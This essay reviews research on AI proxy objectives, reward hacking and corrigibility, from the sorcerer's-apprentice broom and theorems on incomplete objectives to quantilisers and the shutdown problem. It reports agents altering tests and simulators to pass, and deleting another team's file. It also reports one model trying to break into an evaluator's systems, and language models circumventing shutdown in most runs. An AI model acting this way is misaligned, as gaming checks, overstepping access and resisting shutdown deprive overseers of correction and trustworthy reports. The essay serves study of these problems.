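| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Raising the proxy helps at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement, but later it does enough harm to leave the site worse than it was at the start.

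The loss in this example is limited because no more resources can be taken from an attribute that has reached zero. In the main theorem, the loss has no limit when changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. More exactly, for every level of utility u, the possible states with a utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. For any incomplete objective, the robot will then eventually push true utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whatever method the robot uses to raise its score.

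Suppose the first unit of wellbeing that the site sacrifices adds one unit of revenue, the next adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Sacrificing 20 units of wellbeing adds almost 2 units of revenue, so true utility falls by about 18. A site that maximises revenue would keep sacrificing wellbeing, because each unit still adds some revenue. If wellbeing could fall by only 3 units, revenue would rise by 1.75 and true utility would fall by 1.25.

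The theorem is convincing where the things people value compete for resources. But it assumes that they all do, so that reducing any omitted attribute frees a resource the robot can use. The volume of the self-driving car's radio, for example, did not compete with a short journey. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about an omitted concern until we know whether it shares a resource with the target.

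It also applies only to an objective that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an objective can be very short if the designer keeps updating it and the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The website's designers could begin with an objective that mentions only revenue and diversity. The site would bring those to 5 each while engagement stayed at 1 and wellbeing at 7, raising true utility from 16 to 18. The designers could then switch to an objective that mentions only engagement and wellbeing, which would also reach 5 each, bringing the total to 20, the highest possible. But it is hard to get a robot to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. Without that restriction, a robot might cut an omitted attribute enormously for a tiny gain in its score, and the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

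### A lower bound in bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure how much information about a designer's values a proxy must contain to be safe. In their model, each outcome has a value to the designer between −1 and 1. She gives an agent a proxy that also scores outcomes, but she must write it before anyone knows what environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy is "consequentialist" because it scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

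Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing a robot that doesn't know how to act with one that doesn't know what people want. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises an objective unrelated to what people want, such as the output of an untrained network that scores camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, and the result would probably be terrible. The paper assumes that the useless robot does much better by the designer's values than the skilful one. It sets a safety threshold somewhere between their levels of performance and calls anything below it catastrophic, so catastrophes in this model come from competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

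The theorem says that a proxy can keep the agent's expected performance at or above the threshold only if

I ≥ (1/p) × D, where D = t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

The symbols mean the following:

- I is the information that the proxy contains about the designer's true values, in bits.
- t is the safety threshold.
- b is the baseline term, which is the average true value of maximising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value.
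- p is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.

Let the safety threshold be 0.5, the baseline term 0.01 and attainability one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33,

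and the proxy must contain at least 2.33 × 1,000,000, or about 2.3 million bits.

A shopping example shows where the formula comes from. A woman sends an agent to buy a present in a town she knows nothing about, and gives it an endless catalogue that ranks every possible present. Only 1% of presents are good, and any particular present has a one-in-a-million chance of being on sale there. Telling the agent about one good present is almost useless, because the town probably doesn't sell it.

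It is as if someone had sorted all the presents at random onto a million shelves and the town had only one of them. The agent will buy whichever present on that shelf ranks highest in the catalogue. Since the woman doesn't know which shelf it will be, her ranking has to work for all of them. On each shelf, raising the chance that the top-ranked present is good from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about her tastes. Nothing she says about one shelf helps with another, so she must provide at least 2.33 million bits in total.

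### Is the bound high enough to matter?

A file of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, smaller than most phone photographs. If the designer conveys her values by choosing between pairs of options, each choice provides at most one bit, so she would need at least 2.3 million choices. A large company could make that many, but one person could not. The conclusion that nobody could write a safe objective therefore depends on attainability being much lower than one in a million. Lowering the baseline term has far less effect, since reducing it from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 to about 9.

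Marklund and colleagues think attainability is much lower. They describe a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of every future prompt, input and log entry. One such record might take terabytes to describe, and the agent would have almost no chance of producing exactly that record, so the designer would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of records.

Attainability can easily be that low. Suppose the description of each outcome includes the results of 50 coin tosses that the agent can't influence. Then no outcome has an attainability above about one in a quadrillion, and the bound rises to more than 300 terabytes. But this seems to be the wrong answer, because a designer who doesn't want a flood doesn't want one however the coins land, and she can say so in a sentence.

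The bound gets so high because the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. On that assumption, an agent that learns a flood is bad after heads learns nothing about a flood after tails. Describing outcomes in more detail lowers attainability but also makes this assumption less believable.

Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups that the agent knows in advance. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are unrelated. Attainability now means the chance of reaching a group. If the coins don't affect which group an outcome belongs to, the agent may be almost certain to reach "the cauldron is full and the workshop is dry", and the bound falls to a few bits. One group that the agent can nearly always reach is enough to lower the bound this far, because the formula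 uses the most attainable group. For an agent that manages an electricity grid, "the grid runs as it did yesterday" looks like such a group.

They reply that grouping is unlikely to help, but they must also assume that in any given environment, the agent can attain either all the outcomes in a group or none of them, so that a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. The coins are a counterexample, because in an environment where they will land in a particular order, the agent can attain only outcomes that include that order. A group that ignores the coins therefore contains a few outcomes the agent can attain and a great many it can't.

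So the theorem alone does not show that a safe objective needs terabytes of information. A pessimist would also have to show that people's values remain a patchwork even after we group together everything they regard as equivalent, and that an agent can't rely on reaching any of the groups.

Part of this is plausible. In Marklund and colleagues' electricity grid example, the agent's score depends on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This greatly increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw the trick could penalise it, but there may be too many such tricks to list. People's values clearly carry over from one sequence of coin tosses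 to another, but it is less clear how far they carry over to situations nobody has thought about, and the theorem doesn't help us estimate that.

### Why a little optimisation can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can supply, they are enough to specify some proxy that improves on acting with no information, as long as the agent optimises it only gently. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that among the policies that look equally good in advance, some may turn out better than others.

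In their model of gentle optimisation, the agent starts with probabilities for choosing at random among those policies. It multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × expected proxy score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. λ measures how hard the agent optimises. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it gets closer to always choosing the policy with the highest expected score.

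The same formula shows how a proxy can help at first and then do harm. Suppose an agent starts with these three kinds of plan:

| Kind of plan | Starting probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 39.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploits a loophole | 0.1% | 2 | −1 |

As the agent optimises harder, the averages change as follows:

| λ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
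|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.98 | −0.96 |

At λ = 2 the agent mostly chooses good plans and rarely exploits a loophole. At λ = 10 it almost always exploits one. The proxy score rises throughout, so an observer couldn't use it alone to decide when to stop. Goldilocks' law has the same weakness, because it establishes that a safe amount of optimisation exists but doesn't specify the amount.

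In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its judgements and optimised a language model's answers against these proxies. As the optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Larger proxies and those trained on more data did better. The models are now very old, and a reward model is not a person, but the experiment showed that the pattern occurs in real systems as well as in theorems.

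Developers already limit optimisation. They often penalise a language model for moving too far from the version that existed before reinforcement learning, or they stop training early. Both methods also limit how much the model can improve.

### How often current systems cheat

Much of the recent evidence comes from counting how often AI agents engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the task properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes one of the cases,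 in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. As with the broom, the instruction mentioned one thing and left out another that competed with it for the same resource.

Every model in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked systems outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs for each model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The true rates may be higher because AISI's monitor misses some cases.

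Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found much more cheating when 22 models attempted 23 tasks from another cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating.

These percentages are hard to compare. Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of successful runs, whereas the other figures are shares of all runs, and a task offers an easier shortcut when its solution is on the internet. Differences between models on the same test are more informative. AISI found no clear trend of cheating increasing with capability, which suggests that cheating isn't simply what capable systems do with imperfect objectives. It concluded that the details of a model's training have a large effect.

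### Do trained systems maximise their reward?

Both theorems are about agents that maximise their objective, and some AI researchers doubt that training produces such agents. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned reward more likely, but the system need not have reward as a goal or look for new ways to get it. A girl whose parents praised her for brushing her teeth may keep brushing them as an adult without ever looking for easier ways to win praise. If AI systems are like her, a flaw in the reward matters only if the system came across it during training.

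Marklund and colleagues accept part of this, noting that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system's parameters before releasing it. The released system does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective, and whether it behaves as though it did is an open question.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, agree that training doesn't produce systems that satisfy their objective, but they find this alarming. They identify three sources of error: the best behaviour may be too complex for the model to represent, the training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best settings. The limited sample is the most serious problem, because it changes what the system learns to aim at. For example, a program trained to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves may have learned partly to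 recognise leaves. On their view, even a developer who wrote a perfect objective would get a system with a somewhat different one. They also argue that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so developers need a principled limit on it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks imperfect training makes systems safe. But it shows only that a system's aims may be wrong, and the theorems also require that the system pursue those aims to extremes. A system that weakly pursues a slightly wrong aim resembles the agent at λ = 2, which did better than one that ignored the proxy.

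The measurements fit neither picture well. An agent that alters the tests that check its work is doing more than repeating a habit its developers meant to teach. But an agent that maximised its score would take every useful shortcut it found, and it is hard to believe that GPT-6.2 Astra found one in only 0.8% of runs.

Low cheating rates like this are also evidence that what systems learn can carry over to new situations. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, so a model that rarely cheats on them has probably not just memorised the right behaviour. But the effect may not extend to harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from nearby files. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on the standard tasks took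 them more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model is able to solve the task honestly.

Cheating carries over to new tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. After seeing a teammate get away with cheating, 94% of agents cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen a teammate cheat successfully, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

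### Harmless cases and patches

Optimists can also point out that most known cases of reward hacking did little damage and that developers fixed many of them. Marklund and colleagues agree that most examples in earlier research were harmless and that designers can usually prevent a particular failure by changing the objective.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly in ways other than reward hacking. A language model rated the damage as negligible in 40.7% of the reports, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and they could be misleading in either direction, because users are more likely to write about dramatic failures than dull ones and can't report failures they never noticed.

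Patches can be very effective. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple changes to the test environments cut the rate of cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, without reducing the number of tasks models completed. Instructions seem less reliable. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. The cheating also shifted from searching the internet towards probing the test's own infrastructure, a pattern Yudkowsky called the nearest unblocked strategy. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes break an instruction not to cheat while mentioning it in their written reasoning.

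A developer can patch only the failures that somebody notices. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. To catch cheating, AISI relied on an automated monitor and on people who read the records, and it warns that these methods may work less well as models become more capable. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert, and the attempt failed because AISI had secured those systems well.

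The many harmless cases that people patched are therefore good evidence about failures that people can see and undo, but weaker evidence about an agent like the one that managed the electricity grid. That agent would have passed every test in its altered simulator until the blackout.

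## Whether a different function or a different decision rule stops the overflow

The broom overflowed the cauldron because it maximised the expected score of a function that left out most of what Mickey cares about. Since nobody knows how to write the complete function, researchers have proposed changing the function's shape, changing the machine's decision rule, making the machine uncertain about its objective, or adding an off switch.

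### A ceiling on the score

The oldest argument for a ceiling on utility comes from the coin game that Bernoulli discussed in 1738, now known as the St Petersburg gamble. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, you win 2ⁿ dollars. The average prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit. Someone whose utility grew in proportion to her money would give everything she owns to play once.

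Bernoulli's slower-growing utility solves this version. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, the game has an expected utility of 2, the same as $4 for certain. But if the prizes are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ dollars, the expected utility is infinite again. Every utility function with no upper limit has a game like this. A function that never exceeds 1 avoids this problem, because an average of numbers no greater than 1 can't exceed 1.

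A ceiling on utility also protects an agent from promises of vast rewards. Suppose a machine gets one point per paperclip, and a stranger offers it 10³⁰ paperclips in exchange for a factory that will make a million. If the machine thinks the stranger has one chance in 10²⁰ of keeping his word, the offer is worth ten billion paperclips on average, so it hands over the factory. If its score for n paperclips is instead n/(n + 1,000,000), the factory is worth 0.5 and the offer is worth less than 10⁻²⁰, so the machine refuses.

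The drawback of a function with a ceiling is that it must flatten out somewhere. If the same formula counted lives saved, the second billion lives would add about as much to the score as the first 500. A designer can move the flat part further away by replacing the million in the formula with a larger number, but can't remove it.

None of this stops the broom from causing an overflow, because its function was already bounded, as Soares pointed out in his talk for MIRI. The bound does keep the gain from extra buckets small enough for a modest penalty to outweigh, but someone still has to think of the penalty.

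### Targets that the machine can overshoot

Another proposal is to penalize overfilling the cauldron as much as underfilling it. Mickey could give the broom a score of 1 if the water is between 90% and 100% of the way up the cauldron, and 0 otherwise. Once the cauldron looks full, another bucket would probably spill over the brim or leave the level unchanged, so the broom has much less reason to pour.

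But the broom still can't be certain that the level is right. Each additional gauge would make it slightly surer, just as each extra bucket did, so it keeps installing gauges if the function doesn't penalize them. It may also guard the cauldron against leaks and evaporation, like the factory that took over its suppliers to make exactly 15 widgets. A workshop full of gauges is better than a flooded one, but the function still doesn't limit the resources the broom may use to become more certain. And if the score comes from the gauge rather than from the water, the broom can get the maximum score by jamming the gauge at 95%.

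Supporters of target ranges also make a broader argument from biology. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, point out that organisms keep quantities such as temperature within limits (homeostasis), and that overshooting harms the very thing the organism was regulating. With several targets, the function also rewards balance. If the penalty is the sum of the squared distances from the targets, missing one target by 20 gives a penalty of 400, while missing two by 10 each gives 200. A plain sum of two quantities doesn't reward balance, so a machine can often maximise it by pursuing one and neglecting the other.

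### What two language models did with targets

A function of the right shape is useful only if the system acts on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on simple 100-step tasks and ran each task ten times. At each step, the model received the current levels and its reward as text and output the amounts to consume. Random changes also raised or lowered the levels.

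With a single target, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent targets of 100 each, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one resource. These are some of the steps from GPT-4o mini's most extreme run:

| Step | Amount of A taken | Amount of B taken | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −5 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | +3 | +33 |
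| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The correct amount of B from step 12 onwards was zero. Pihlakas (2025) adds in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that the rewards turned negative and the model ignored them.

Another task had two resources, A and B, with no upper target. Each additional unit of a resource was worth less than the last, and the model could take at most 10 units per step, so the best policy was to take about the same amount of each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with mixed amounts, then took 10 units of A and none of B at every step from step 11 to the end, finishing with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. Telling the models to balance the two helped, but some runs still failed.

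Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their recent actions. This seems to fit the table better than their comparison of these failures to a runaway optimiser. The model increased its consumption of B in steps of five (15, 20, 25, 30), as it would if it were continuing a pattern. A system maximising B would have no reason to do that. The model also kept A close to its target throughout, which shows that it could still follow a target. Copying is no safer for whoever depends on B, but it calls for a different remedy. A developer could try deleting the record of earlier steps, since the models needed only the current levels to work out the best action.

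Pihlakas and Kuriakose aimed to illustrate kinds of failure, and they report no failure rates. They did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025. Pihlakas later announced plans to test more models and compare remedies, but nobody seems to have published results for newer models. Today's systems often complete software tasks that take a person a day, so the failures of two small models from 2024 are weak evidence about current systems.

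### Accepting what is good enough

Mickey could keep the function and change the decision rule. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold, such as 0.95. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide when they can't examine every option.

The rule removes the pressure for more, because a satisficer has no reason to replace one acceptable plan with another. Arbital thinks this makes filling the cauldron a genuinely limited task, because there is no endless series of plans that each satisfy the rule better than the last. But the rule also accepts plans that Mickey would hate:

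| Plan | Probability that the cauldron is full | Acceptable at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it halfway | 0 | No |
| Pour until it looks full | 0.99 | Yes |
| Pour until the workshop floods | 0.9999 | Yes |
| Build a hundred brooms to guard it | 0.99999 | Yes |

The broom carries out the first acceptable plan it finds, so the result depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with the simplest, it will probably pour until the cauldron looks full and stop. In another order, a plan that causes the flood may come first. The broom could also write a second program that maximises the probability of a full cauldron and leave the job to it, since this plan easily passes the threshold.

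Mickey could add that the broom must choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort. That excludes the hundred brooms, but it makes the broom an optimiser again, because it now minimises effort. If opening the town's water main takes one movement and carrying buckets takes fifty, the broom opens the water main.

Setting the threshold too high can also cause trouble. With the earlier figures, a threshold of 0.999 would make the broom pour four extra buckets. An even higher threshold rules out every ordinary plan and leaves only extreme ones, so Mickey must know roughly how well an ordinary plan works to set the threshold safely.

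### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that limits extreme plans directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a machine meant to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans human traders would make. It ranks those plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how common each plan was in the original distribution.

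If ordinary traders would choose a plan with probability P, the quantiliser chooses it with probability P/q if the plan is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary trading plans would crash the market, and that q is 1%. In the worst case, all of the disastrous plans are also among the most profitable, so they survive the selection. Their probability is then at most

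(1/10,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/100.

A maximiser would be certain to crash the market if the crash scored highest. Quantilising limits the risk of any disaster that ordinary behaviour rarely causes, including disasters the designer never thought of. A broom that quantilised over the ways people fill cauldrons might pour a few extra buckets, but it would not build a spacecraft to fetch more water, because people filling cauldrons don't do that.

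How small q should be depends on how bad a disaster is. Suppose a crash costs $10 million, and that the better plans earn the following amounts on average if there is no crash:

| Plans kept | Average earnings | Highest possible chance of a crash | Expected cost of crashes at that chance | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | $2,000 | 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Top 10% | $12,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
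| Top 1% | $20,000 | 1% | $100,000 | −$80,000 |

In this worst case, keeping the top 10% is slightly better than imitating traders, and keeping the top 1% is much worse. To work this out, the designer has to estimate how often disasters happen and how much they cost, but she doesn't have to list them.

The guarantee also applies to each choice separately. If the machine quantilises every morning with a 1% chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For ordinary traders, the chance over the same period would be only about 1%. The machine can avoid this by ranking plans for the whole 100 days and choosing once, but that requires knowing what ordinary behaviour over 100 days looks like.

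The most serious limitation is that a quantiliser can't do much better than the best ordinary behaviour. Suppose a laboratory wants a cure that an ordinary researcher would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding. To make success likely, q would also have to be about one in a trillion. At that setting, a disaster that was equally unlikely under ordinary behaviour could become certain, so the guarantee is worthless. Quantilising suits tasks that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better, but it offers little protection on the tasks for which people want superhuman machines.

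### A machine that isn't sure what people want

Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about their objective gives a machine a reason of its own to accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, analysed the idea in 2016 as the off-switch game, which Benavoli and colleagues used as the basis for their model of when a machine defers. In the game, a robot can either carry out its plan at once, which amounts to evading the switch, or first put the plan to a person, and she can then switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain whether she would like the plan.

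Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot assigns probability p to its being good. If she always knows which it is, asking her first is worth 10p, because she stops the plan if it is bad. Acting without asking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. When p is 0.7, asking is worth 7 and acting without asking is worth 4, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

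Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. Putting the plan to her is then worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

This is better than acting at once only if p is less than 1 − e:

| Robot's confidence in the plan (p) | Act at once | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 97% | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

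In this example, the robot defers only while it thinks its own judgement is less reliable than hers. At 97% confidence, it already prefers to bypass someone who errs one time in twenty. When it is completely certain, it gains nothing by asking even a person who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking carries any penalty, a completely certain robot will not ask that person either.

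That is a problem when the robot's confidence is unjustified. A robot that is wrongly 99% sure that flooding the workshop is a good idea will also calculate that asking is a waste of time, and this is when she most needs the switch. The game replaces the problem of writing the right objective with the problem of giving the robot the right uncertainty. In particular, the robot must never rule out the possibility that she cares about something it hasn't considered.

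The robot and the person may also disagree about the facts. If the robot thinks she doesn't know about the drain in the workshop floor, it will see her decision to stop the water as a mistake, even if it understands her wishes perfectly. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreements undermine the guarantee, both in the original game and in their own version.

### Writing the switch into the function

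A designer who doesn't want to rely on the robot's estimates can put the switch in its objective. Soares considered a broom that scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed its suspend button, and 1 for being suspended if somebody has. Suppose it can fill the cauldron with probability 0.9 but can suspend itself with certainty. Its expected score is then higher with the button pressed, so it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten Mickey into pressing it. If suspending itself were harder than filling the cauldron, it would have a reason to keep Mickey away from the button. It might also exploit the definition of "suspended" by standing still while a second broom keeps pouring.

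The obvious correction is to make both situations equally good:

U = U(normal) if nobody has pressed the button, and U(suspend) + θ if somebody has,

where θ is the best expected score on the normal function minus the best expected score on the suspend function. Here θ is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the broom expects 0.9 either way and gains nothing by influencing Mickey.

The broom also gains nothing from having a button that works. Suppose the button's wire gets in the way of the buckets, and cutting it would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 0.9 to 0.901. The broom would cut the wire because, as Soares explains, the combined function makes it plan as if the probability of a press were 0. The broom would also let a programmer delete the button's code as useless, and it might build other brooms without a button. MIRI had found no function that would let operators switch the broom's goal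 while giving the broom a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to influence whether it is used.

Thornley later proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to Soares's function. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, or it can raise or lower the probability that someone will press it. If x is that probability, and the agent values its future at A without a press and B with one, then for an expected-utility maximiser its prospects are worth

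(1 − x)A + xB.

The agent prefers the smallest x it can get if A is larger, and the largest if B is larger. Thornley's proof uses six assumptions about preferences and no utility function. The assumptions include transitivity and that the agent cares about what tampering with the button leads to but not about the tampering itself. Another theorem shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two futures.

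An agent that valued A and B exactly equally would leave the button alone, but any small improvement to one future would make the agent prefer it. Thornley hopes to build agents with a preferential gap between short and long runs, which would remain despite such an improvement. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to have this kind of gap in simple grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the game. The agents learned to choose the length of the game almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

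Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. If a short game yields one coin and a long game 99, an agent that picks the length at random averages 50, while one that extends the game gets 99. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this drawback. It matters only where an agent can affect how long it runs, but that includes harmless cases, such as a cleaning robot that should plug itself in when its battery is low. If the robot were neutral about how long it ran, it might not do so.

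### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown lexical priority instead. Their robot gets a bonus for shutting down if the person tells it to and for staying on if she doesn't. The bonus has to depend on her instruction, because a robot that always got it for shutting down would switch itself off, and one that always got it for staying on would resist shutdown. If a system learns from examples that don't record which instruction she gave, it will learn to prefer whichever result she wanted more often.

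No fixed bonus is large enough. If each task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 makes the robot abandon one task, but not three tasks worth 30 together. An infinite bonus also fails, because adding 3 or 5 to infinity gives the same total, so an obedient robot's score would no longer depend on how well it did its work. Benavoli and colleagues therefore keep two scores and rank obedience to the instruction ahead of the task.

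This solves the problem within their model, where the robot directly chooses whether to shut down. In practice, the robot could only make obedience more or less likely, so it would again pursue tiny gains in probability, as the broom did. If testing the button's wiring once more raises the probability that a future shutdown will work from 0.999999 to 0.9999995, that test outranks any amount of water under lexical priority. The broom would therefore keep testing and never fill the cauldron. The designer could instead give priority only to how the robot responds once it has received an instruction, which is easier to make certain, but then the robot would again have no reason to protect the wire.

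The model also takes the person's instruction as given. A robot that persuades her not to say "shut down" matches her instruction perfectly and can finish its task. To rule this out, the designer would have to define persuasion, which is no easier than listing the ways to interfere with a switch. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a system. They stress that its surroundings must also be ready for it to stop, as an aircraft needs a pilot who can take over from the autopilot.

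### Is a shutdown request just another event?

Thorstad thinks that theorems like Thornley's leave out the important possibility that an agent can prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

An agent may shut down when asked because the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. Continuing is then worth about 9. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, and the agent would rather shut down. An agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. It then isn't indifferent to tampering with the button after someone has asked it to stop, so Thornley's theorem no longer applies.

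Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that machines will resist shutdown in an emergency. But his first reason assumes that the agent's objective counts the catastrophe as a loss, and his second assumes that it includes respect for people's wishes. The broom's objective does neither. His reply therefore works for a machine that has already learned much of what people care about, and the difficulty discussed earlier was how to ensure that it has. Thorstad would answer that this is too pessimistic, since a machine can be far from perfectly obedient and still care enough about people to heed an emphatic warning.

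Experiments have given some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

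These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and Thorstad notes that none of the tasks involved serious harm. But Benavoli and colleagues point to Schlatter's finding that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers write the system prompt to govern a whole conversation and intend it to take precedence, but these 2025 models did not give it anything like lexical priority.
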